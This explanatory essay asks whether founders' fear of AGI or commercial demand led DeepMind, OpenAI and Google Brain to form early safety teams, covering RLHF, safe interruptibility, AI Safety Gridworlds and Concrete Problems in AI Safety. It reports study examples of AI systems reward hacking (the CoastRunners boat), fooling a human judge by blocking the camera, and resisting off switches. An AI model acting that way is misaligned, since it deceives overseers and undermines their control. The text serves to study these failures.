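# Google Brain, FAIR and Microsoft Research as comparison cases for early AI lab safety teams

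## The question and how the labs are compared

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) pay researchers to study how future systems might go wrong and how people could keep control of them. Much of that work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. AGI risk is the possibility that AI at or above human level escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. An AGI safety team means named staff whose main job is research on keeping future, more capable AI under control and doing what people intend. Responsible-AI work instead deals with harms of current systems, such as bias, loss of privacy, abuse and unreliability.

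DeepMind and OpenAI both had AGI safety teams in the 2010s, before either had sold or released a product built on its own general-purpose models. Both also had founders who had publicly called AGI dangerous. Years before either lab had a chatbot, people who worried about AGI developed methods that later made chatbots good enough to sell. Did the labs hire them because the founders were afraid, or because AI products were always going to need this kind of work?

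The method at the center of the puzzle is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of which of its outputs is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores whatever the system does, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Their way around the problem was to show a person two short clips of the system at work, each one or two seconds long, and ask which was better. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learned to guess the answers. It gives every moment of a clip a score $\hat r$, and it puts the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

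$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $\sigma$ is a clip, $o_t$ is what the system observes at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. The system then practices to collect as much predicted reward as it can, while people go on comparing fresh clips and the predictor keeps adjusting. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

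OpenAI and DeepMind staff wrote that paper together, including Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind. The introduction cites recent concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of AI systems, and presents the method as a step toward addressing them. But the abstract opens with the need for systems that "interact usefully with real-world environments". The paper therefore gives both a safety motive and a practical one, and its text does not establish which led the labs to fund the work.

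RLHF paid off commercially four and a half years later. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a set of language models trained with RLHF, the default for customers of its paid API. In its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said this was the first time its alignment research, the work on making models do what people intend, had gone into its product. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from its earlier model, GPT-3, with 175 billion. The extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Any company would want such an improvement for so little extra training, whatever its founders thought about AGI.

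### Two explanations

According to the belief explanation, early safety teams arose because founders believed AGI risk was serious enough to need work now, and had said so before the team existed. The best argument for it comes from economics. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, sets out why companies normally spend money on safety: customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. These pressures weaken when customers cannot judge how safe a product is, and further when the harm falls on people who never bought it. The paper's example is a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. An AGI catastrophe would be an extreme case, since nearly everyone it harmed would be a bystander. If that is right, ordinary business reasons would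 hardly ever lead a lab with no customers to fund a full-time AGI safety team, so somebody with power over hiring must have wanted one for other reasons. Askell and her co-authors do not draw this conclusion about teams, but it follows fairly directly from their account.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known version of the historical claim in his August 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (also circulated as *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*). The essay tries to explain why people who fear AI do not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. Part of Alexander's answer is that the founders of the leading AI companies started them because they were worried about AI safety. He points to Legg, who had written about superintelligence in his doctoral thesis, to a remark by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about pausing to study systems as they approach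 superintelligence, and to OpenAI's founding statement, which mentioned how much damage human-level AI could do. He adds that the safety teams at such companies do good work and get proper funding "because the companies like AI safety".

Alexander is less sure of the motives than that summary suggests. He admits he does not know what OpenAI's founders were thinking, given that their lab probably started a race with DeepMind, and he attributes Elon Musk's part in it to impulse. In later notes, preserved on an archive page for *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, he wrote that he had meant the essay as an overview of opinions, not a defense of one side.

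Alexander offers little evidence on the other half of the comparison. He warns that if the worried labs slowed down, the lead would pass to companies "like Facebook and Salesforce" that care less about safety, citing Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's description of warnings about existential risk as "irresponsible". The essay does not discuss Google Brain or Microsoft, and it does not claim that Facebook had no safety team. Alexander gives good reason to think that the leaders' beliefs differed, but he leaves open whether their labs' staffing did too.

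The demand explanation says that safety research grew because companies needed its techniques to make products usable. This is compatible with some founders having been frightened. Fear might get a handful of people hired, but on this view companies add money and staff when the research starts to improve something they can sell. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) analyze the field in roughly these terms in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They name three corporate incentives for safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Their example of usefulness is RLHF, which began as a safety technique and also makes models more helpful. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Human feedback accounted for 31 of them, or 39%. They found no papers on how to contain an AI that does not share its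 developer's intentions, and none specifically on risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

That distribution looks much like what commercial incentives would produce, but the fit is loose. The human-feedback category includes methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and Delaney and her co-authors consider debate too immature to help any system now in use. All the papers also date from after OpenAI began selling access to its models, so they cannot show why anyone formed a safety team in the 2010s. In a footnote to the same report, Delaney and her co-authors accept the main premise of the belief explanation, that reducing large-scale AI risks was among the important founding motivations of all three companies. They nevertheless left company values out of their analysis, partly because they could not tell how such values would affect the choice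 of research topics.

People disagree about how much products needed the research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who was first author on the RLHF paper, argued that RLHF was not very important to the bottom line, that training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. A critic in the comments replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and called Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that was reportedly trained without RLHF, "economically unviable". The claim about Sydney's training is weak evidence because it rests on another commenter's guess.

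The critic had a better point, which is evidence against the demand explanation. If RLHF was valuable, profit-minded labs should already have been building it, but the only one he could name besides OpenAI was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. This is too strong, because DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But DeepMind, like OpenAI, had founders who worried about AGI. The more valuable one thinks RLHF was to a business, the odder it is that the labs that pioneered it were the ones where people feared AGI.

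### Why labs with skeptical leaders matter

DeepMind and OpenAI had both the belief and the team. Two such cases cannot show that one caused the other, because anything else the two labs shared would explain the teams equally well. For instance, both set out to build AGI, and a lab might study how to control AGI simply because it expects to build it. A reply to Alexander, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, makes the related suggestion that researchers who build AI and researchers who try to make it safe both want a technological utopia and see AI as the best tool for reaching it. The survey by Delaney and her co-authors has the same gap, since by their own account it covers three companies founded partly out of concern about risk. They mention that some of their criteria would also have admitted Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google.

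Labs whose leaders were less worried can help test the demand explanation, but how they help depends on the version being tested. In the plain version, demand comes from products already on sale. This can't explain DeepMind and OpenAI, which had teams but no products. A defender can instead argue that a lab anticipated demand, either because it expected to sell something one day and prepared for it, or because it wanted a reputation for safety to attract talented staff. Both reasons also apply to labs led by skeptics.

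| The lab's situation | Belief explanation | Demand from current products | Demand from expected products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried founders, no product | Team | No team | Team |
| Skeptical leaders, no product | No team | No team | Team |
| Skeptical leaders, product on sale | No team | Team | Team |

The middle row is the useful one for the 2010s. If skeptical labs had no AGI safety teams before they had products, that is evidence against the idea that anticipated demand could create a team by itself. If they did have such teams, founders' beliefs were not necessary. The bottom row became testable only later, once those companies were selling their own chatbots.

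Five labs supply the cases:

- DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, Google has owned it since 2014, and Hassabis leads it.
- OpenAI: it began in 2015 as an independent nonprofit with the backing of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who later became its chief executive.
- Google Brain: Google started it in 2011, Jeff Dean led it, and Google merged it with DeepMind in April 2023.
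- Facebook AI Research (FAIR): Facebook, now Meta, opened it in 2013 under Yann LeCun.
- Microsoft Research: Microsoft set it up in 1991, and Eric Horvitz, one of its senior AI researchers, came to direct its laboratories in the 2010s.

Five is a small number, and the labs differ in much besides their leaders' opinions.

### What counts as a belief, a team and a product

A risk belief counts only if it was public, predates the team, and came from someone with power over hiring: a founder, a chief executive or the head of the lab. Without this test, the belief explanation could be made to look true by finding a worried quotation for every lab that had a team. A junior researcher's fears do not count, and neither do beliefs adopted later. In 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* quoted Altman on a security incident that he had "felt very viscerally",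 while Zuckerberg complained of a discourse full of doom. Those remarks show that the two men still disagree, but they are not evidence of why OpenAI hired safety researchers a decade earlier. The same test applies to skepticism, and Zuckerberg's dismissive comments are early enough to count. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, places them in 2017, well inside the period.

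A team requires named staff and a continuing program of work. Even an influential paper is not enough, because researchers at large labs write on many subjects and then move on. The 2017 RLHF paper would not by itself show that either OpenAI or DeepMind had a team. The work must also concern future, more capable AI, which is narrower than what some of the literature measures. Askell et al. use "responsible AI development" for everything from biased credit decisions to military escalation, and Delaney et al. include misuse as well as accidents, so their findings cannot be used directly as a count of AGI safety teams. A lab with no team on the public record may still have had people working quietly. Delaney et al. list several reasons why companies hold back safety research, including fear of helping a competitor.

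The comparison runs from about 2010, when DeepMind began, to 2020, when OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3. Microsoft Research is much older, but only its record in that decade is comparable.

The term "pre-product" fits OpenAI well but is a poor fit for labs inside large companies. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already using machine learning to rank search results, order news feeds and filter spam when their labs took up the methods behind today's chatbots. DeepMind has had the same kind of parent since 2014. Google Brain, FAIR and Microsoft Research were part of companies with AI products throughout the decade compared here, which is why the definition is based on general-purpose models. Even that distinction is not sharp, because in 2019 Google put BERT, a general-purpose language model from its own researchers, into its search engine. The older products also gave these companies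 a reason to pay for work on bias and privacy, whatever their leaders thought of AGI, because a company whose software ranks news or recognizes faces has to answer to customers, journalists and regulators. A responsible-AI group at one of these companies in the 2010s is therefore what we would expect under the demand explanation, and it does not count as an AGI safety team.

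## DeepMind and OpenAI: founders who feared AGI and their early safety teams

### Legg's warnings and the founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of very capable AI before DeepMind existed. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly a mathematical study of ideal agents, programs that could learn to do well in almost any environment if they had unlimited computing power. The last chapter discusses machines that people might actually build. Legg wrote that most researchers treated the topic as nearly taboo, but that even a small chance of such machines in the foreseeable future made it important to start thinking about what they would be like. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction to AI risk, quotes his description of superintelligent AI as "something approaching absolute power".

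Legg also took these ideas to the public. In October 2009 the events site Upcoming (2009) listed a talk by him with the same title as his thesis. The notice mentioned his $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that worried about superhuman AI. The Lecture List also advertised a two-hour talk by Legg at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October. Anyone who joined or funded DeepMind in 2010 could easily have found out what he thought.

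Legg was much blunter in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and he answered written questions for LessWrong, a forum where people discussed AI risk. He put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 (an estimate TIME later cited) and 90% by 2050. Asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction within a year of reaching human level, he said he did not know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He ranked AI as the top risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind, and thought the world should spend much more on the problem. This clearly counts as a risk belief, since a founder stated it in public about five years before his lab's first safety papers.

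Legg was less sure that safety research could come first. He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody could make a system safe without knowing how it would work. He thought some theory was possible in advance, but expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. A founder with that opinion might well build for a few years and hire safety researchers once there was something to study. DeepMind did roughly this, although the interview doesn't show that Legg planned it.

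Legg's co-founders are harder to classify. Mustafa Suleyman worried about a wide range of harms from AI, many of them social. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, was calmer in public. When journalists asked him about Elon Musk's warnings in February 2015, he replied that any technology worth worrying about was many decades away, though it was good to start the conversation. All three founders had signed an open letter the month before, calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft had signed it too, so the signatures barely help distinguish the labs. At DeepMind, the argument that founders' beliefs explain the early safety team depends heavily on Legg.

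Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first big investor, was probably not the source of any wish for a safety team there. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine history, records that Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did, and he had said in a 2009 talk that his biggest fear was that it would take too long to arrive.

### What DeepMind asked of Google

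Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $600 million. According to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, the deal was reportedly conditional on Google creating an ethics board. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google Acquires London-based AI Company DeepMind for $500m* credited the news to The Information and said the board was meant to ensure that Google did not abuse the technology.

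Hodson's history gives more detail, much of it from anonymous sources. Hassabis spent a good part of 2013 negotiating the terms, which included a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under it, a board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. Facebook had also been in serious talks to buy the company, which gave the founders some leverage, and they used part of it to ask for oversight of a technology that did not exist. That was an unusual request for a startup, and it is hard to explain by the needs of any product.

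Legg's fears may not have been the main reason for the request, however. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Suleyman was the leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. His concerns extended well beyond AGI, so the board is evidence that the founders wanted limits on Google, but not clear evidence that they all feared losing control of a machine.

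The condition also proved weak. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the board and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened it and that its business was confidential. More recently, the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes the resignation of Alex Turner, who says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for nearly anything, including autonomous weapons. It calls this the kind of outcome that Hassabis's condition for selling DeepMind was meant to prevent. None of this changes what the founders wanted in 2014, but the private board was a way to govern the company, and DeepMind still had no group whose job was safety research.

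### DeepMind's first safety researchers

That work became visible in 2016 with "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked how to build a system that does not learn to resist being switched off. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns some reward for sorting boxes indoors and more for fetching boxes from outside. It often rains, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it inside to protect it. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot collects from going outside, so it may learn to stay indoors.

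Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many systems keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward they can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they move the estimate toward a target. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In Sarsa, $a'$ is whatever the system does next, even if a human forced it, so interruptions lower the estimated value of going outside. Q-learning instead uses the best action available in the next situation, whether or not the system takes it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in their sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible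 too.

The result is neat but was of little use to a business in 2016, when no company sold machines capable of avoiding their off switches. Even so, it was one paper by two people at different institutions, not the work of an established team. Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna both joined DeepMind that year to work on safety, and by November 2017 there were enough people for "AI Safety Gridworlds" to have eight authors, including Legg.

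The gridworlds are small computer games, each built around one way that an AI system can go wrong. In one, an agent has to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved. The designers based the agent's reward only on the goal, but they also scored it on a hidden performance function that took the box into account. An agent could therefore earn a high reward and still score badly on the performance function. Other games tested whether agents misbehaved when a supervisor was absent, or interfered with their own off switch. The team tested two leading learning systems of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and neither performed satisfactorily across the set.

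DeepMind's safety team dates from 2016 if one counts from the arrival of dedicated researchers, or from 2017 if one counts from the start of a continuing series of publications. The team's name had appeared in public by September 2018, when staff opened a blog called DeepMind Safety Research and signed its first post as "the DeepMind safety team". The 2016 date best fits the definition of a team as named staff whose main job is safety, but the evidence for 2017 is firmer.

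All three dates are well before DeepMind put its first general-purpose model, Gemini, on the market in December 2023, after the merger with Google Brain. DeepMind always had some commercial work, though. Mobile Marketing Magazine reported in 2014 that DeepMind's first applications were in simulations, e-commerce and games, and in 2016 its software was helping to cool Google's data centers. Those uses gave DeepMind practical reasons to care about reliability, but they do little to explain research on off switches.

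### OpenAI's founders and their emails

In February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman published an essay, "Machine intelligence, part 1", in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that even a machine that was indifferent to people, rather than evil, could wipe them out while pursuing some other goal. In the second part, a week later, he asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence.

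Musk had been saying similar things since 2014, when he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and notes that he gave $10 million of his own money to study the danger. The gift was announced in January 2015, almost a year before he co-founded OpenAI, and went to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that distributed it to outside researchers.

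Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the founders' private emails public. These are better evidence than essays or interviews because the founders wrote them to each other while deciding what to do. In May 2015, Altman told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he sent Musk a plan for a lab that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, and said that "safety should be a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to the plan.

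That line about safety is the closest any founder of either lab came to writing down the intention before acting on it. Altman was making safety part of the organization's design before it had staff or anything to sell. He had already published the same fear of AI for a general audience, so he did not invent it for Musk, though he knew Musk was rich and shared the fear, and may have worded the plan to appeal to him.

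The emails also reveal a different fear, about who would own AGI. In February 2016 Musk told Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed with him that Hassabis might create one, and they worried that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI would let Musk do the same. Fear of a dictatorship is a good reason to start a second lab, but a much weaker reason to hire researchers who study whether AI will obey anyone.

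OpenAI's public announcement of December 2015, which Brockman and Sutskever signed, said that a leading lab should put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, and that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". It did not announce a safety team. Before then, the researchers and engineers who founded the lab with Musk and Altman had said far less in public than either of them about AGI as a threat. Thiel, who feared slow progress, was among the donors. As at DeepMind, the recorded alarm came mostly from a couple of people, in this case the co-chairs, Musk and Altman.

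### The safety team at OpenAI

Dario Amodei, who had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at Google Brain, moved to OpenAI in mid-2016 and came to lead its safety work. Paul Christiano joined full-time in early 2017. The safety group may not have amounted to a team in its first few months, but a program was already under way.

One of its first public results, in December 2016, came from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers trained a system to score as highly as possible. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles to hit them, while the boat caught fire and crashed into others. It never finished the race, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players. Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark presented this as a small case of a general problem. People often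 reward something that is easy to measure because they cannot specify what they want, and a capable system will exploit the difference between the two.

OpenAI had no product that this work could improve. When it announced its founding, it promised research free from any need to make a financial return, and the safety program started while that was still true, both legally and in practice. By the summer of 2017 the founders were arguing over whether to set up a for-profit company, because they expected AGI to need more computing power than donations could buy. A defender of the demand explanation can argue that they had future revenue in mind from then on, but that argument does not apply to Amodei's arrival a year earlier.

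OpenAI launched its first commercial product in June 2020, when its safety program was about four years old. The product was an API that let customers' programs use GPT-3. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about risks from advanced AI, had granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's director had joined OpenAI's board. The grant can help explain how the safety program grew, but the program had already begun when the money arrived.

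### The experiment on human preferences

In June 2017 the two labs jointly published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", by Christiano and his colleagues. It directly addressed the reward problem seen with the boat by having the system learn its reward from people's choices between pairs of video clips of its behavior.

Suppose the reward predictor, the network that guesses those choices, gave the first clip a total score of 3 and the second a total of 1. It would then put the chance that the person preferred the first at $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or about 88%. The researchers trained the predictor to make this loss as small as possible:

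$$\text{loss} = -\sum \Big( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons so far, and $\mu$ represents the person's answer. If she chose the first clip, $\mu(1)$ is 1 and $\mu(2)$ is 0. If she thought the clips equally good, both values are one half, and if she could not compare them, the researchers discarded the pair. In the example, the predictor's loss is about 0.13 if she chooses the first clip and about 2.1 if she chooses the second, so a confident mistake leads to a large correction. The researchers also allowed for human error by assuming people answered at random 10% of the time.

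To reduce the human effort needed, they trained several predictors at once and asked contractors to judge the clips on which the predictions differed most. Each judgment took only a few seconds. With 700 judgments, simulated robots learned a range of movements nearly as well as robots that had the true reward formula. The backflip took about 900. Atari games needed around 5,500, and the results were more uneven. The system never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning on Breakout. It did better in the racing game Enduro because people rewarded progress toward passing other cars, which the system otherwise struggled to discover by trial and error.

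People had to keep giving judgments throughout training. When the researchers collected all the judgments at the start, the system exploited gaps in what the predictor had learned. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. A system trained to please a human judge could also learn to fool the judge. In another experiment, a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to succeed. These failures are why safety researchers cared about the method and also why they did not think it solved the problem.

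None of the tasks was a product. The labs tried the method on simulated robots and old video games three years before OpenAI sold anything, and OpenAI's safety researchers applied it to language models in 2019, again before there were customers. Demand from existing products therefore cannot explain the work, but demand from expected products might, because the method was already cheap enough that it could have appealed to a manager who had never thought about AGI. The paper estimates that an Atari run used about $25 of rented computing and five hours of labor, worth about $36 at the US minimum wage.

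Academic researchers had been training simple agents from pairwise preferences since the early 2010s, so the idea itself did not require people who feared AGI either. Christiano and his colleagues acknowledged that they followed the same basic approach. They made it work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks, using few enough judgments to be practical, and the safety teams gave them the time and computing power to do so. The experiment is decent evidence that early safety teams mattered to the history of RLHF, but much weaker evidence that nobody else would have developed it.

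### Did the founders' beliefs lead to the hiring?

In OpenAI's documented history, Altman published his fear of AGI, wrote safety into the plan, got Musk's agreement and opened a lab that had a safety researcher within about seven months. This sequence is unlikely to be a coincidence. Still, the emails don't include a decision to recruit Amodei for safety work, and he arrived with a research agenda that he and his co-authors had already worked out. The founders' beliefs could have mattered by making OpenAI a place where someone like him wanted to work, even if they didn't set out to build his team.

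At DeepMind, Legg connects the founders' fear of AGI to the safety research. He was worried about AGI by 2008, helped found the company in 2010, and co-wrote two of its best-known early safety papers in 2017. Because he did some of the research himself, his worry probably had something to do with it. He has also told TIME that he would often talk to people about how soon AGI could arrive and the risks it might bring, to "see how they react to it", because many found the idea "completely bonkers". He thought it important that people be comfortable with ideas beyond the current state of the art. But any company trying to build AGI would want staff who are comfortable with strange ideas, and Legg does not say there that he was looking for people to make AGI safe.

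Legg's fear of AGI also doesn't explain the timing. If it had been enough by itself, DeepMind could have had a safety researcher in 2010, but its first ones appeared around 2016, at almost the same time as OpenAI's. By then, deep learning had begun to work, which gave researchers systems to experiment on, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Musk's grants had made AI safety a subject that a young scientist could plausibly choose. The founders' beliefs may have determined which labs were ready to hire these people when they became available. That is a narrower role than the belief explanation usually gives them, and it would allow researchers to start the same work at a lab whose leaders had no such fears.

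## Google Brain: safety research started by staff

Researchers at Google Brain started safety research even though none of the lab's leaders had publicly called AGI a serious danger. While still at Brain, Dario Amodei wrote the research agenda that he later took to OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which also came from Brain, became one of the field's most influential papers. This suggests that safety research can start at a lab without a founder who fears AGI.

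### What Brain's leaders thought about AGI

Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado founded Brain, and Ng later became the best-known skeptic of AI risk among them. In early 2015 he told an interviewer that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* has his reasoning. Ng accepted that dangerous AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but he worried more about AI's effect on jobs. He saw no path to dangerous AI from the software that he and others were writing, and so no productive way to work on preventing it. English-to-Chinese translation systems, for example, had already processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, which suggested to him that human-level AI would need very different algorithms.

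Ng made the same comparison on a conference stage in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). By then he had been at Baidu, the Chinese search company, for almost two years. His remark is evidence of how one of Brain's founders saw the subject, but he had no say in whom Brain hired when its staff began working on safety.

In August 2016 the Brain team answered questions on Reddit. According to ACS's *Why AI Needs Diversity* (2016), Dean, who ran the lab, wrote there that he wasn't worried about an "AI apocalypse" but was concerned about "AI safety and policy" and the lack of diversity among AI researchers. In an October 2017 interview for Gigaom's *Voices in AI* (2017), he guessed that systems with fairly broad intelligence might exist in twenty or thirty years, though with wide error bars. He expected the effect on humanity to "almost uniformly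 be good", and compared it with the shift from farming to industry.

Dean was therefore much less dismissive than Ng. His guess about timing was not very far from Legg's even odds by 2028, but the two disagreed about what would happen next. Legg thought human extinction was a real possibility, while Dean talked about an intelligent sidekick that could find and summarize every paper on a topic in twenty seconds. Dean made both statements after *Concrete Problems* came out, so they cannot establish what he thought beforehand, but he had no record of expressing alarm earlier.

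Executives above Brain were at least as calm about AI risk. In September 2017 John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, told a conference that he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse". Fortune (2017) also quoted him calling the leap from current AI to superhuman intelligence "borderline irresponsible".

Larry Page, who ran Google and then its parent company Alphabet, seems to have gone further. At a party in California's wine country, he argued with Elon Musk about whether machines might replace people. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument, wrote in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* that Page defended digital life as a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "specieist" for favoring humans. Tegmark was not a neutral witness, because he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded. Musk has told much the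 same story many times. Page's account is missing, and a remark at a party doesn't count as a public statement under the rules of this comparison, but it fits what his executives said on the record.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, worked part-time at Brain from 2013. In a 2015 New Yorker article, "The Doomsday Invention", he said he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. He did expect political systems to use the technology to terrorize people, but said he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In May 2023, soon after Google announced that it would merge Brain with DeepMind, he resigned so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He had come to think that machines smarter than people might be much closer than he had assumed. His change of mind came seven years too late to explain any safety research in 2016, and he had never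 run the lab.

### How Amodei and Olah came to write the paper

Amodei explained his motives two months after publication, in an interview published by Conn (2016). He had come to the problem through his work on speech recognizers at Baidu, before he joined Google. There he noticed that a system trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers did very well on that kind of speech but terribly on accents or background noise. In 2015, Google's photo app labeled Black people as gorillas. Amodei blamed both the classifier and its training data, which contained too few people with dark skin. He became more concerned when he took up reinforcement learning, because systems trained that way act on the world directly. Google was already using AI to control power use in its data centers.

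When he looked for earlier research on such failures, he found it scattered across subfields whose researchers took little notice of each other's work. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about machines smarter than people. He found their work thought-provoking but preferred to study failures he could test in existing systems. By his account, no manager asked for the paper.

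*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom worked at Brain. Two of these, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were joint first authors, and the third was Dan Mané. The others were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) credited the Brain researchers with leading the work, so the paper can fairly be called Brain's.

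The outsiders made important contributions, though. Steinhardt and Christiano had already written informally about AI safety, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledged those writings as inspiration for parts of the paper. Christiano had a Future of Life Institute grant from the program that Musk had paid for, so Musk, who feared AGI, helped to pay for a paper led from Page's company. The 29 people thanked for feedback or discussions include Legg, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and several people from organizations concerned about AGI, as well as Dean and Corrado. The beliefs of researchers, their friends and an outside donor were important to the paper, but Brain's founders did not have to share them.

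Google Brain's leaders did have to allow the work. Google Research's *Google Brain Team's Mission* described a lab whose members set their own research agendas. This offers a third explanation for why a lab does safety research, besides founders' fears and commercial demand. A lab that lets hundreds of people choose their own topics will end up with some safety research if a few of them care about it. Its leaders only have to tolerate the work, which is easy when the project is one paper.

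### Five ways a cleaning robot can fail

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior caused by poor design. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, may have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough, or may have a good objective and still get harm because the system learns badly. They illustrated all five of the resulting problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

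A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because its objective doesn't include the vase. This is a *negative side effect*. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but an office has too many breakable things to list. A more general remedy would penalize any change to the surroundings, measured as the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the room's present state, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. But this would also give the robot a reason to prevent changes made by other people, and it might put back a chair that an office worker had moved. A better baseline would be how the room would have looked if the robot had stood still, though standing still is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is holding something heavy.

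Another idea was to penalize the robot for having influence, even if unused, so that it wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Researchers already had a measure of influence called empowerment, which is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. But empowerment measures fine control more than size of impact. A robot that can only choose whether to press a button has one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts the power to a million houses. A robot has large empowerment but little impact if a person in the room writes down everything it does.

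*Reward hacking* means collecting the reward without doing the job. If the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. Six months later, OpenAI's boat did the same kind of thing in a real experiment when it circled a lagoon to collect points.

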